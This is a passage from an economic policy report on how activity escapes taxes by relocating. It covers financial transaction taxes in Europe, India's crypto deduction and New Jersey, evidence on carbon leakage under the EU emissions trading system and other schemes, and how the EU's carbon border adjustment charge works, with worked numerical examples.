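AMAFI's study of the 2025 increase found that trading in taxed French shares fell below its level at the start of the year, while trading in large German, Spanish, Italian and British companies stayed above it. Trading in smaller French companies, which the tax doesn't cover, also rose. AMAFI represents firms that dislike the tax, but it accepts that the higher rate may not be the only cause. The increase came the day before the United States announced sweeping tariffs, which disturbed markets everywhere. An opposition amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, supports the tax. It cites a finance ministry estimate of about €500 million in extra revenue and says that no capital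 flight followed.

### The European Union's attempt

A tax covering many countries would leave fewer places to move trades to. The European Commission proposed one for the whole EU in 2011, but EU tax laws need unanimous consent and several governments objected. In 2013 it proposed a version for 11 willing countries, with minimum rates of 0.1% on shares and bonds and 0.01% on derivatives. That version combined the issuance principle with a second rule, which taxed a trade if either side was based in a participating country. A French bank dealing in American shares would have owed the tax under the second rule, but could have avoided it by trading through a company based outside the 11 countries.

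The countries never agreed on the details. Estonia, one of the 11, dropped out, and the talks had stalled repeatedly by the time Colliard and Hoffmann published in 2017. In October 2025 the French opposition was still asking the government to support the remaining ten countries' plan. France and Italy introduced narrower taxes of their own, and Spain introduced a similar one in 2021.

### India's deduction on crypto trades

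India is the closest recent parallel to Sweden. Since 1 July 2022 it has required 1% of the value of most cryptocurrency sales to be withheld as an advance payment of income tax. Traders can claim back anything withheld beyond the tax they owe, but until then frequent trading quickly ties up their money. If prices don't change, someone who keeps reinvesting the same funds will have had 63% of them withheld after 100 sales.

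Indian exchanges deduct the tax themselves. Indians who used a foreign platform still owed it in principle, but no Indian company was involved to collect it. Bitcoin has no equivalent of CREST or Euroclear France, and a buyer can get the same coin abroad. The tax on sales therefore became, in practice, a tax on using a local exchange.

The best-known estimates come from the Esya Centre, a technology policy institute in New Delhi. In January 2023 it estimated that about $3.9 billion of trading had moved from Indian to foreign platforms between February and October 2022, and that Indian exchanges had lost 81% of their volume in the months after the deduction began. In a second report that November, it estimated that Indians had traded about $42 billion on foreign platforms in the year to July 2023, more than 90% of their total trading.

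The first dollar figure covers trading that moved abroad, while the second covers all trading abroad, including business that Indian exchanges might never have had. Cryptocurrency prices also collapsed in 2022, India began taxing gains at 30% that April, and Indian exchanges had trouble getting banks to handle their customers' payments. The Esya Centre wanted the deduction cut to 0.01%, so it was not neutral. Still, the deduction explains why Indians would prefer foreign platforms, which a worldwide slump does not.

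### New Jersey's servers and the threat to leave

A transaction tax can also fail before it takes effect. Most American share trading runs through data centres in northern New Jersey, including the New York Stock Exchange's in Mahwah and Nasdaq's in Carteret. In July 2020, with the pandemic draining the state's budget, a bill in the New Jersey legislature proposed charging firms that handled at least 10,000 financial transactions a year a quarter of a cent for each one processed electronically in the state. The charge would have applied to processing by servers in New Jersey, wherever the investors, brokers and companies were.

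The exchanges threatened to leave, and in late September the New York Stock Exchange showed that it could by running one of its smaller markets, NYSE Chicago, from a backup data centre in Illinois for a week. Nasdaq discussed a move with the governor of Texas. Exchanges keep backup sites in case of disaster, so they had already paid much of the cost of relocating. A permanent move would have been harder, because trading firms pay to keep their own machines beside the exchange's and would have had to move them too.

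The bill never became law. The exchanges' threat to move was probably not the only reason, since New Jersey raised money that autumn by borrowing and by increasing income tax on people earning over $1 million. But the threat made the tax look risky even though no market moved permanently. Without such a move, the episode can't be used to measure a leakage rate.

Texas has since tried to use the same worry to attract exchanges. In November 2025 its voters approved a constitutional amendment that bans taxes on securities transactions. Texas had no such tax, so the ban did not change what anyone paid. It assures exchanges thinking of moving there that a future legislature cannot impose one without another statewide vote.

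| Tax | Taxable event | Easiest escape | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British stamp duty | Transfer of a British company's share | Derivatives | Steady revenue; lower turnover; 16% of trading in ADRs in late 1992 |
| France, 2012 | Net purchase of a large French company's share by the end of the day | Derivatives or same-day trading | Lasting fall in trading, most likely 3–10%; little sign of relocation |
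| Italy, 2013 | Net purchase of a large Italian company's share by the end of the day | Using an exchange, at half the rate | Over-the-counter trading down 85%; no fall on the exchange |
| India, 2022 | Sale of cryptocurrency, in practice through an Indian exchange | A foreign platform | Over 90% of trading abroad, by the Esya Centre's estimate |
| New Jersey, proposed 2020 | Processing a trade on a server in the state | Moving the servers | Never became law |

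## How much has carbon pricing pushed emissions abroad?

Governments usually charge a carbon price at the plant that burns the fuel. A firm has to produce elsewhere to escape it, and moving a cement works costs far more than sending a share order to London. We would therefore expect carbon pricing to push less activity abroad than Sweden's tax on share trading did, and most measurements support this. But fuel and electricity are easier to move across borders than cement works, and most of the measurements come from years when carbon prices were low and governments protected the firms most likely to leave.

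### How emissions move

Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2018) distinguishes shifts in production, shifts in investment and effects on fuel markets. Production shifts when a carbon price raises a European steelmaker's costs and its customers buy from Turkey instead. No plant has to move, because the Turkish mill can run more hours and the European one fewer. Investment shifts more slowly. A company may keep its old furnace running in Europe but build the next one in a country without a carbon price, and that choice can last for decades.

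A firm can also lose business because of a carbon price that it doesn't pay itself. Aluminium smelters, for example, use a lot of electricity, and power stations pass on their carbon costs to customers. Umweltbundesamt calls the result indirect leakage.

The fuel channel, in which lower domestic demand makes fuel cheaper abroad, works even for activities that can't move, such as heating homes.

### The fuel left unburned

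A simple model shows how much the fuel channel can matter. Treat the world as a single market for one fossil fuel, and define three quantities:

- s is the share of the fuel that people outside the taxing country consume.
- e is the foreign elasticity of demand, the percentage by which foreigners increase their consumption when the price falls by 1%.
- h is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which producers cut output when the price falls by 1%.

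Suppose the taxing country cuts its consumption by c percent of the world total, and the price falls by x percent. Foreigners then burn e·x percent more than before, which is s·e·x percent of world consumption. Producers cut output by h·x percent. Consumption and output have to match, so the cut at home minus the increase abroad equals the cut in output:

c − s·e·x = h·x

This gives c = (s·e + h)·x. The leakage rate is s·e·x divided by c, and x cancels out:

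leakage = s·e / (s·e + h)

If s = 0.8, e = 0.5 and h = 1, and the world burns 1,000 units of fuel, the taxing country burns 200 and other countries burn 800. If the taxing country cuts its use by 14 units, the price falls by 1%. Other countries then burn 0.5% more, or 4 units, and producers extract 1% less, or 10 units. The leakage rate is 4/14, or about 29%.

The result depends heavily on how producers respond to the lower price:

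| Supply elasticity (h) | Leakage rate when s = 0.8 and e = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 9% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 0.25 | 62% |
| 0 | 100% |

In the last row, producers extract the same amount whatever the price, so foreigners burn everything that the taxing country leaves.

With the other numbers unchanged, smaller countries have higher rates of this kind of leakage. A very small country has an s close to 1, which gives a leakage rate of 33%. Its policy lowers the world price only slightly, but nearly all the world's consumers pay that lower price. A coalition that burned 60% of the world's fuel would have a leakage rate of only 17%.

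The model leaves out differences between fuels. If cheaper gas leads foreigners to burn less coal, their emissions may even fall. But the fuel channel also appears important in larger models. Böhringer and Rosendahl (2026), in *Understanding Carbon Leakage*, simulate climate policy in the European Union and find that more emissions leak through fuel markets than through lost competitiveness, unless fuel supply responds strongly to price and demand responds weakly. Free allowances and border charges don't directly address this channel. Chen and colleagues suggest policies aimed at fuel supply, such as an extraction tax.

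### What economic models forecast

Most forecasts of leakage come from computable general equilibrium models, which represent the world economy as a system of equations for industries, households and trade. Researchers fit the equations to data, add a carbon price in one region, and calculate how production and emissions change everywhere. The forecasts depend on the model's assumptions.

Branger and Quirion's survey of such models found leakage rates of 2% to 41%, according to Misch and Wingender's *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (2021). In a 2012 comparison organised by Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum, 12 modelling teams used a common set of scenarios. Their forecasts without border measures ranged from 5% to 19% and averaged 12%. Chen and colleagues reviewed 25 modelling studies of emissions trading and found a range from −8% to 90%, with an average of 27%. That average is probably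 too high for a typical national scheme, because many of the studies cover only energy, and some cover a single American state or region.

The forecasts differ partly because modellers assume different numbers of participating countries. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, covering another 10% of the world's emissions lowers the forecast leakage rate by about 5 percentage points. In one of the studies they review, leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's effort. Modellers also make different assumptions about how readily buyers will replace domestic steel with foreign steel. Babiker, whom Misch and Wingender cite, obtained leakage rates from 25% to 130% by varying assumptions about such substitution and about how firms compete.

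The assumed response of fuel supply also matters a great deal. Boeters and Bollen (2012), in *Fossil Fuel Supply, Leakage and the Effectiveness of Border Measures*, point out that most models don't set this response directly but derive it from an equation in which the natural resource is a fixed quantity. Many models also don't allow capital to move between countries, which rules out investment leakage.

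### Trade and multinational companies

Much of the evidence on what actually happened comes from the EU emissions trading system (ETS). It began in 2005 and covers power stations and large industrial plants, which produce around 40% of the EU's emissions.

Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, looked for leakage within multinationals, where it should be easiest because a company with plants on several continents can shift production without building anything. They used emissions data for 2007 to 2014 that 1,122 multinationals reported by country or region to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit. Of these companies, 261 owned plants in the ETS. If the carbon price was driving emissions out of Europe, Europe's share of a company's emissions should have fallen faster in those 261 companies than in the others.

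The study found no sign that regulated companies had shifted emissions from Europe to their operations elsewhere, and its results rule out a leakage rate above 14%. These companies seem to have cut emissions outside Europe as well, perhaps because they used the same cleaner methods everywhere. The result also held for companies in industries that the European Commission considers especially likely to move. But the study covers only shifts within a company, so it wouldn't detect a European cement firm losing customers to an unrelated Turkish one.

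Trade data can show that kind of loss. Naegele and Zaklan, whose work Dechezleprêtre and colleagues summarise, examined whether the ETS had increased Europe's net imports, measured by the value of the goods and by the estimated carbon emitted in making them. They found no increase on either measure. Earlier work on cement, steel and aluminium had reached similar conclusions.

Colmer and colleagues compared French manufacturers inside and outside the ETS. From 2008 to 2012, the regulated firms cut emissions by 8–12% relative to the others, without reducing employment or value added (the value of output minus the cost of inputs). Both would probably have fallen if the firms had cut emissions by moving production abroad. This evidence is indirect because the comparison doesn't include emissions in other countries, but it fits the trade results.

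### Using energy prices instead

Carbon prices varied little between 2005 and 2015, which makes their effects hard to detect. Misch and Wingender therefore studied energy prices, which taxes raise by different amounts in different countries and industries. Their data for those years cover 38 countries and 21 sectors. A 1% rise in an industry's energy price reduced its emissions by 0.52% and the carbon in its exports by 0.32%, but had almost no effect on the carbon in imports.

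Misch and Wingender use these figures to calculate a leakage rate of 22% for Germany. German industries emitted about 456 million tonnes a year, and the country's exports contained 154 million tonnes. A 1% rise in energy prices would cut emissions by about 2.4 million tonnes and the carbon in exports by 0.5 million. Misch and Wingender assume that foreign producers would emit that 0.5 million tonnes instead. Together with a very small rise in the carbon in imports, this equals 22% of the cut in Germany's emissions.

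The average leakage rate for all the countries is 25%, but the rate varies with a country's size and openness to trade. It is 7% for the United States, 14% for China and 35% for Belgium. For 15 western European countries acting together it is 15%, which is lower than most of them would have separately, because emissions shifted among them through trade no longer count as leakage.

These rates could be too low because Misch and Wingender leave out the fuel channel, arguing that a small country has little effect on consumption abroad. But as the formula shows, a small effect on a very large amount of foreign consumption can be large compared with the country's own cut. The rates could also be too high, because the method treats any fall in the carbon content of exports as a rise in emissions abroad. If a German mill exports the same amount of steel but makes it more cleanly, the method wrongly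 counts the fall in carbon as leakage.

A newer study finds less leakage in most industries. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) estimates rates for individual manufacturing industries in many countries. The median rate is about 3% but the average is 14%, so a minority of industries must leak much more than the rest. These include basic metals and industries in small open economies.

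### New investment

Companies have been more willing to change where they invest than where they produce. Koch and Basse Mama found that the ETS encouraged German multinationals to invest abroad, but the effect came from a small group of firms with relatively little capital in buildings and machinery. Borghesi and colleagues found that the ETS had a small effect on the number of foreign subsidiaries that regulated Italian firms opened and a larger effect on production in their existing ones, especially in industries that trade a lot.

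The German result is reassuring about heavy industry, because firms that own plants such as blast furnaces usually can't move easily. But these plants eventually need replacing, and firms could build the new ones abroad, so the result is less reassuring about the long run.

D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2025), in *Environmental policy and investment location*, estimate how a country's carbon price affects the chance that a firm will put new capacity there. Firms that use a lot of energy, or can't easily switch to cleaner fuels, are more likely to invest outside the ETS. In an earlier version, Galeotti and D'Arcangelo (2022) report that little investment was diverted in total, and conclude that this diversion did not, on its own, justify the generous compensation that governments gave firms to stay.

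Some evidence suggests that the effect has grown. *The pollution haven effect and investment leakage* examines foreign investment projects by companies in the ETS from 2013 to 2020. Unlike research on the scheme's more lenient early years, it finds that polluting firms were more likely to invest in countries with weak environmental rules, and that emissions leaked as a result.

### Evidence of larger leakage

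Some studies, including *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries* (Känzig, Marenz and Olbert, 2024), have found considerably more leakage. That paper covers African subsidiaries of multinationals in manufacturing, mining and oil between 2010 and 2019. Its final sample has 776 companies with 4,519 subsidiaries in 39 countries.

The first comparison is between France, which introduced a carbon tax in 2014, and Germany, which did not. The French tax started at about €7 a tonne and reached €44 by 2019. After it began, emissions around French-owned subsidiaries in Africa rose by about 2.5% relative to those around German-owned ones, and the gap widened over time. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect just includes zero.

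The main analysis covers carbon prices across Europe. It measures each company's exposure by where its European assets were before 2010 and how carbon prices in those countries later changed. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, a typical difference between companies, was associated with a 2.4–3.2% rise in emissions around the company's African subsidiaries. The effect was stronger in countries with weaker environmental policies. Exposed companies also invested less in Europe, but their worldwide investment did not change significantly, which is consistent with their having moved some operations.

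The emissions data are the weak point. Few African subsidiaries publish their emissions, so Känzig and colleagues used a database that divides Africa into squares about 11 kilometres across. Its compilers divide each country's total emissions among the squares using population, roads, the location of firms and similar information. If a country's industrial emissions rise, squares with factories will show an increase even if those factories didn't emit more. When Känzig and colleagues compared only subsidiaries in the same African country in the same year, the effect shrank to about 0.9% but remained statistically significant.

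The African findings don't necessarily contradict the 14% limit, because a percentage increase in a small subsidiary's emissions can offset very little of the reduction at home. For example, a company might emit 1 million tonnes in Europe and 50,000 in Africa. If a carbon price leads it to cut its European emissions by 10% and its African emissions rise by 3%, Europe's cut is 100,000 tonnes and Africa's increase is 1,500, so the leakage rate to Africa is 1.5%.

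Känzig and colleagues' national figures are harder to reconcile with small leakage. In low-income countries, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to European carbon policy was associated with a rise of about 5% in total emissions. Känzig and colleagues also note that production moving to Africa brings economic growth, so policies to prevent leakage may harm poorer countries.

Böning, Di Nino and Folger (2023) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Benefits and costs of the ETS in the EU*, published by the European Central Bank. They compared emissions from regulated European industries with those from the same industries elsewhere between 2000 and 2016. They found that the ETS sped up the decline in Europe's emissions by 2 to 2.5 percentage points a year. But emissions from the same industries outside the EU rose by more than Europe's fell, which they take as evidence of leakage.

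That inference is doubtful. Emissions from steel and cement would have risen outside Europe after 2005 even without the ETS, because China and other emerging economies were building so much. Böning and colleagues use foreign industries to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the ETS, so they can't also attribute the whole rise in those industries' emissions to it. The growth of Swedish share trading abroad raised the same problem. The study also had to use broad sectors that only roughly match the industries in the scheme.

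Aichele and Felbermayr studied the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for richer countries. They found that countries with targets imported 8% more carbon in goods from countries without them. According to Misch and Wingender, Aichele and Felbermayr calculated a leakage rate of around 40%. But a Kyoto target applied to a whole country, so its effects are difficult to separate from other changes there at the time. Naegele and Zaklan also question how the treaty could have had this effect.

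### Electricity across state lines

Electricity is much easier to move than steel. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) is an emissions trading system for power stations in several northeastern American states. A utility in New York can buy electricity from a power station in Pennsylvania over existing lines without its customers noticing.

According to Chen and colleagues' review, buyers inside RGGI imported power, mainly from efficient gas plants nearby, instead of making local coal plants more efficient or switching to cleaner fuel. Outside the scheme, coal generation rose slightly and generation from other sources rose substantially, though the size of the latter rise is very uncertain. RGGI began just as American gas was becoming cheap, which would have increased gas generation anyway. One study that tried to separate the two effects found that cheap gas had a larger effect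 on gas use than RGGI did.

The carbon leakage rate depends on which plants replace the lost output. Suppose a coal plant inside the scheme emits 1 tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour and a gas plant outside emits 0.4. If a megawatt-hour moves from the coal plant to the gas plant, all the taxed activity has left the scheme, but the leakage rate is only 40%. If it moves to an outside coal plant with the same emissions per megawatt-hour, the rate is 100%.

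Models of the American electricity sector produce leakage rates in this range. Caron and colleagues estimated 45% for California's scheme. In a separate study, Daubanes and colleagues estimated 42% but warned that the total could exceed 100%, because American producers exported coal that power stations no longer used and gas production increased worldwide.

The same thing can happen inside Europe. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) gives the example of the Netherlands adding its own carbon price for power stations. If Dutch emissions fall by a tonne and the country imports electricity that causes a tonne of emissions elsewhere in the ETS, the leakage rate is 100%. Chen and colleagues think this kind of leakage is less likely where the state controls the grid, as in China, because buyers have less freedom to switch.

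### How the measurements compare

Chen and colleagues screened the research on emissions trading, discarded studies with weak designs, and combined the results of the rest where they could:

| What researchers measured | Studies combined | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Emissions moved within a company | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
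| Power generation outside American schemes | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Investment outside the scheme | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

These averages are on different scales and are not leakage rates, so the 1.07 for investment doesn't mean 107%. Only the interval for investment excludes zero, and Chen and colleagues conclude that investment is the main way emissions trading has caused leakage.

It is less clear how many tonnes of carbon this involves. Some of the studies counted subsidiaries, and a company may open a subsidiary abroad without moving any emissions there. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, who modelled investment more directly, also found an effect but thought the total was small. Carbon prices seem to influence where firms expand, but they do not seem to have moved a large amount of emissions abroad by the time these studies ended.

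The evidence on shifting emissions within a company also differs by country. In China's regional pilot schemes, regulated firms shifted emissions to unregulated firms under the same owner. In the Japanese schemes in Tokyo and Saitama, companies cut emissions at unregulated sites too. The Chinese firms responded within a few years to an average price of only about $5 a tonne, so even a low price can shift emissions. But moving to another province is easier than moving to another country.

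None of these studies captures leakage through world fuel prices, which has been estimated only with models. The studies compare regulated firms or industries with unregulated ones, and cheaper oil or gas affects both groups. Every study in the table could therefore find zero leakage even if cheaper fuel raised emissions abroad by a quarter of the reduction at home.

### Low prices and free allowances

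The evidence supports the conclusion that a country can safely price carbon alone, but only for the mild policies governments actually adopted. An ETS allowance cost less than €10 from January 2012 to January 2018, according to *The effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on emissions* (Bogachev and Venmans, 2026). Most measurements of the EU scheme come largely from that period or the few years before it. But the price in 2021 was 12 times as high as in 2016, according to Böning and colleagues.

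Leakage may not grow smoothly with the carbon price. For example, a plant might emit 1 million tonnes a year and have no affordable way to cut emissions, while moving would cost its owner the equivalent of €30 million a year. At a carbon price of €10 a tonne, the owner would pay €10 million a year and stay. At €80, staying would cost €80 million, so the owner would move and all of the plant's emissions would go abroad. A researcher who studied the plant only at €10 would find no leakage and learn very little about what would happen at €80.

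Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' own theoretical model has a similar feature. As the carbon price rises, companies first invest in cleaner technology, which can also lower their emissions in other countries. If the price keeps rising and enough production leaves Europe, companies have less reason to invest in cleaner plants there, and leakage becomes positive. The paper's conclusion is therefore limited to "modest differences in carbon prices".

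In Chen and colleagues' analysis of forecasts, however, the carbon price has almost no effect on the leakage rate. A higher price increases both the emissions cut at home and the rise abroad, so their ratio can stay the same. The ratio also stays the same in the fuel formula, which doesn't include the carbon price. But models that assume capital can't move are a poor guide to the point at which a plant will close.

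Free allocation also kept many firms from having to pay for all their emissions. It discourages relocation only if a firm has to keep producing to receive the allowances, as in the EU, where a plant that closes stops getting them. Suppose the plant in the example gets free allowances for 80% of its emissions. At €80 a tonne, it has to buy allowances for only the remaining 200,000 tonnes, for €16 million, so it stays. Moving would save money only if the price exceeded €150 a tonne.

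In the ETS's first two phases, from 2005 to 2012, governments gave away most of the allowances. From 2013, power companies generally had to buy theirs, but industries that the Commission thought likely to leave still received many for free. This weakens one of the most reassuring findings, that even the companies most likely to move showed no leakage, because those companies also had the most protection.

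Martin and colleagues, whose work Böning and colleagues describe, found that governments initially gave firms more free allowances than were needed to keep them in Europe. Free allowances also seem to reduce firms' efforts to cut emissions at home, even though firms can sell any they don't use. Bogachev and Venmans cite a study of the sudden price rise after 2017, which found that firms with few free allowances cut emissions by 7% more than firms with many. So free allocation probably prevented some leakage, but it also seems to have led to smaller cuts in Europe, and governments gave up a large amount of revenue.

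The short period studied is another reason for caution. A steelworks or cement plant can operate for decades, and its owner will usually keep running it as long as sales cover the running costs. A study that ends in 2014 covers at most the first ten years of the ETS, and prices were low for most of them. It can detect quick cuts in production, but not an owner's decision in 2030 not to replace a furnace. The large American investors who avoided Sweden's tax took several years just to change how they bought shares.

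### What has happened since 2021?

Bogachev and Venmans have measured the effect of higher prices inside Europe. They matched plants in the ETS with plants of similar size outside it, in Britain, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The matched sample has 1,101 regulated plants and 1,806 unregulated ones. Compared with the unregulated plants, the ETS reduced emissions by the following amounts:

| Period | Reduction in emissions |
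|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 12% |
| 2013–2020 | 18% |
| 2021–2023 | 41% |

The estimate for the last period is the least precise, and the sample consists mostly of smaller plants. Even so, the scheme seems to have cut emissions much more once allowances became expensive.

The study doesn't measure what happened abroad, so it counts a reduction whether a plant installs cleaner equipment or loses half its orders to a foreign competitor. Bogachev and Venmans cite evidence that regulated firms' sales rose between 2005 and 2013, which suggests that they weren't losing customers then, but carbon prices were far lower in those years. The leakage studies described above use data from 2020 or earlier, so they can't show whether the recent cuts involved more leakage.

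Researchers who try to measure how much carbon pricing has pushed emissions abroad will have to account for the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Gas became far more expensive in Europe than in the United States, and some energy-intensive plants cut production or closed. High gas and carbon prices hit many of the same plants at the same time, so it will be difficult to tell how much of the lost production was due to the carbon price.

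The EU is also changing how it protects some heavy industries, gradually replacing free allocation with a charge on imports. Umweltbundesamt's *Export Carbon Leakage* warns that this leaves exporters with rising carbon costs in markets where their competitors pay little or nothing. Steelmakers are substantially exposed because the EU exports about a fifth of the steel it makes.

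## Can a charge at the border prevent relocation?

A border carbon adjustment makes importers pay for the emissions from producing their goods, at the carbon price that home producers pay. If a European steelmaker moves abroad to escape that price, the importer still has to pay it on every tonne shipped back. The charge depends on where the customer is, much as France's share tax depends on which company issued the share. The builders and carmakers who buy the steel mostly stay in Europe even if the steelworks leaves.

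Suppose a company makes 100 tonnes of steel, sells 80 at home and 20 abroad, and faces a carbon cost of €160 a tonne. It could serve the same customers from a country with no carbon price:

| Policy at home | Carbon bill if it stays | Carbon bill if it moves | Saving from moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price only | €16,000 | €0 | €16,000 |
| Carbon price and import charge | €16,000 | €12,800 | €3,200 |
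| Carbon price, import charge and export rebate | €12,800 | €12,800 | €0 |

In the last row, the carbon price applies to all steel used in the country and to none used elsewhere, so a steelmaker saves nothing by moving. Governments already run value added tax this way, charging it on imports and refunding it on exports. For carbon, the EU has adopted only the import charge.

A border charge avoids a drawback of giving steel mills free emissions permits. Mills must keep producing to receive the permits, which therefore work partly as a subsidy that holds down the price of steel and leaves builders little reason to use less of it. If imports bear the carbon cost too, European mills can pass it on without losing home customers to foreign rivals, and governments collect revenue from permits they used to give away.

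### How an importer pays

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, according to the European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*. From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. They have owed a charge since 1 January 2026.

The company that brings the goods into the EU is liable, so European authorities don't have to collect money from a mill in India. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2083* (2025) exempts companies that import no more than 50 tonnes a year of steel, aluminium, fertilisers and cement combined. A company that exceeds the limit needs official authorisation and owes the charge on all its imports of these goods, including the first 50 tonnes. The vast majority of importers fall below the limit, but a few large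 companies account for most of the trade, so the exemption should leave out no more than 1% of emissions. Importers of electricity and hydrogen get no exemption.

An importer above the threshold must declare the emissions from producing its goods, known as embedded emissions. It can use figures from the foreign plant, if an accredited verifier has checked them, or default values published by the Commission. Smith, in *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*, reports a charge of €254.13 on a tonne of Indian hot-rolled coil, a basic steel product, at default values. A product manager at CarbonChain, a carbon-accounting firm, thinks actual values could cut this to about a fifth. A fairly clean mill therefore has a strong reason to have its emissions checked, but a mill that emits more than the default has a reason to avoid the check.

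For steel and aluminium, the importer counts only direct emissions, not those from generating the electricity used. The border charge on aluminium from a smelter that runs on coal power is therefore low, even though the smelter's European competitors pay carbon costs through their electricity bills.

### The charge on a tonne of steel

Take a tonne of imported steel with 2.0 tonnes of embedded CO2. Suppose that the benchmark for free allocation, the amount of emissions for which the EU gives mills free allowances, is 1.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. ICAP, a forum for governments with carbon markets, gives the cut in free allocation for 2026 as 2.5%. Mills therefore still receive 97.5% of the benchmark, or 1.365 allowances per tonne, and the importer may subtract the same amount. With certificates at €80, the charge is:

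(2.0 − 1.365) × €80 = €50.80

A European mill with the same emissions also pays €50.80, because it has to buy the 0.635 of an allowance that it doesn't receive for free. Once free allocation ends, both will pay for the full 2.0 tonnes, or €160. For steel that exactly meets the benchmark, the importer's charge is only €2.80 a tonne in 2026, but it will rise to €112 once free allocation ends.

Importers can also deduct a carbon price the producer paid abroad. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) lists schemes in China, India, South Korea, Britain and Turkey among those that count. Only the payment net of free allowances and refunds qualifies. If the mill in the example paid a net €20 at home, the importer would need a quarter of a certificate less and would owe €30.80. An importer who uses default emissions must also use a default carbon price set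 by the Commission. The credit gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon themselves, because otherwise the money goes to Europe.

Importers pay by buying certificates, each covering one tonne of CO2, and surrendering them to the authorities. For goods imported in 2026, they can buy certificates from 1 February 2027 and must submit their declaration and surrender the certificates by 30 September 2027, according to *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (Silva, 2026). Importers with certificates left over can ask to sell them back by 31 October. From 2027, they must also hold enough certificates at the end of each quarter to cover at least half the emissions in their imports so far that year, so they can't leave the whole purchase until the following autumn.

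### Where the scheme stands in December 2026

CBAM's first charging year is nearly over, but no importer has bought a certificate yet. Each quarter's certificate price follows the average ETS auction price. It was €75.36 in the first quarter (European Commission, *Price of CBAM certificates*), €75.28 in the second (Irish EPA, *CBAM Certificates*) and €82.32 in the third (Crane, 2026, *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*). The Commission will publish the last price for 2026 on 4 January.

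Under the law in force, free allocation for these industries shrinks slowly at first and ends in 2034. If the benchmark and the certificate price stayed the same, the charge on the example tonne would rise as follows:

| Year | Free allocation remaining | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | €50.80 |
| 2028 | 90% | €59.20 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | €102.32 |
| 2032 | 26.5% | €130.32 |
| 2034 | 0% | €160.00 |

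In July 2026 the Commission proposed extending the phase-out of free allocation to 2038, as summarised in its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). According to ICAP, the proposal would also restore 15% of the free allocation already removed, starting in 2028. Applied to the current schedule for 2030, that restoration would lower the charge on the example tonne from about €102 to about €94.

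The Commission's aim, as quoted by Carbon Brief, is to "mitigate the remaining carbon leakage risk", so it evidently doesn't think the border charge can yet replace free allocation on its own. The proposal is not law. In November, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) described a leaked compromise meant to shield industry from rising carbon costs. Environmental groups opposed its concessions on free allowances.

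Britain's own scheme, a tax with no certificates to trade, starts on 1 January 2027. According to *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027* (Silva, 2026), the illustrative rates the government published in October imply much lower costs than the EU's. As more countries charge at the border, a plant that moves has fewer customers it can supply without paying for carbon. But if their rates differ, producers will have a reason to send their highest-emission goods to the market with the lower charge.

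### What do models and trade figures show?

Models suggest that border adjustments reduce leakage but don't eliminate it. In the Energy Modeling Forum's 2012 comparison, they lowered the average leakage forecast from 12% to 8%. In Branger and Quirion's survey, the average was 14% without border adjustments and 6% with them. UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, found in its simulations for *A European Union Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2021) that an adjustment would cut leakage from 13.3% to 5.2% at a carbon price of $44 a tonne.

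Lowering the leakage rate from 12% to 8% increases the worldwide reduction by only about 5%, from 88 tonnes to 92 for every 100 that Europe cuts. Much of the remaining leakage comes through fuel prices, which a charge on traded goods doesn't address. The benefit to a particular steelworks could be far larger, because these figures are averages for the whole economy. But many of the models assume that exporters receive rebates, which would make them overestimate how much CBAM reduces leakage.

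Trade figures can't yet show whether CBAM prevents relocation. The steel that was easiest to buy from low-emission producers bore only a small charge in 2026, so its importers had little reason to change suppliers. Importers of higher-emission goods had a reason to bring shipments forward into 2025, which would depress imports in 2026 even if CBAM had no lasting effect. In October 2025 the Commission also proposed cutting the EU's tariff-free steel quotas by nearly half and doubling the duty on imports above them to 50%. A fall in steel imports could therefore have several causes, and it wouldn't show whether Europe had kept any production that would otherwise have left.

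### Exports and the case for a rebate

An import charge doesn't protect the fifth of EU steel that mills export. Once free allocation ends, a mill will owe €160 on the example tonne even if it sells the steel in Egypt. It would avoid that cost by moving to a country without a carbon price.

A rebate would remove that saving, but refunding the carbon cost each exporter had paid would also remove its reason to cut emissions from the steel it exports. The government could instead pay every exporter the same amount per tonne of steel. With a benchmark of 1.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel and a carbon price of €80, each would get €112. A mill that emits 2.0 tonnes would still pay a net €48, while one that emits 1.0 would gain a net €32. Both would still save €80 for each tonne of CO2 they avoided, because the payment wouldn't depend on their own emissions.

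The EU has not adopted export rebates, mainly because they might count as illegal subsidies. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a temporary fund to compensate producers at risk of leakage, provided they invest in cutting their emissions.

### Sending the cleanest steel to Europe

Foreign producers can also reduce the charge without reducing emissions. Suppose a company has a modern mill that emits 0.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel and an old one that emits 2.0. Each makes a million tonnes a year, and the old mill supplies Europe. After free allocation ends, those exports will incur a charge of €160 million a year.

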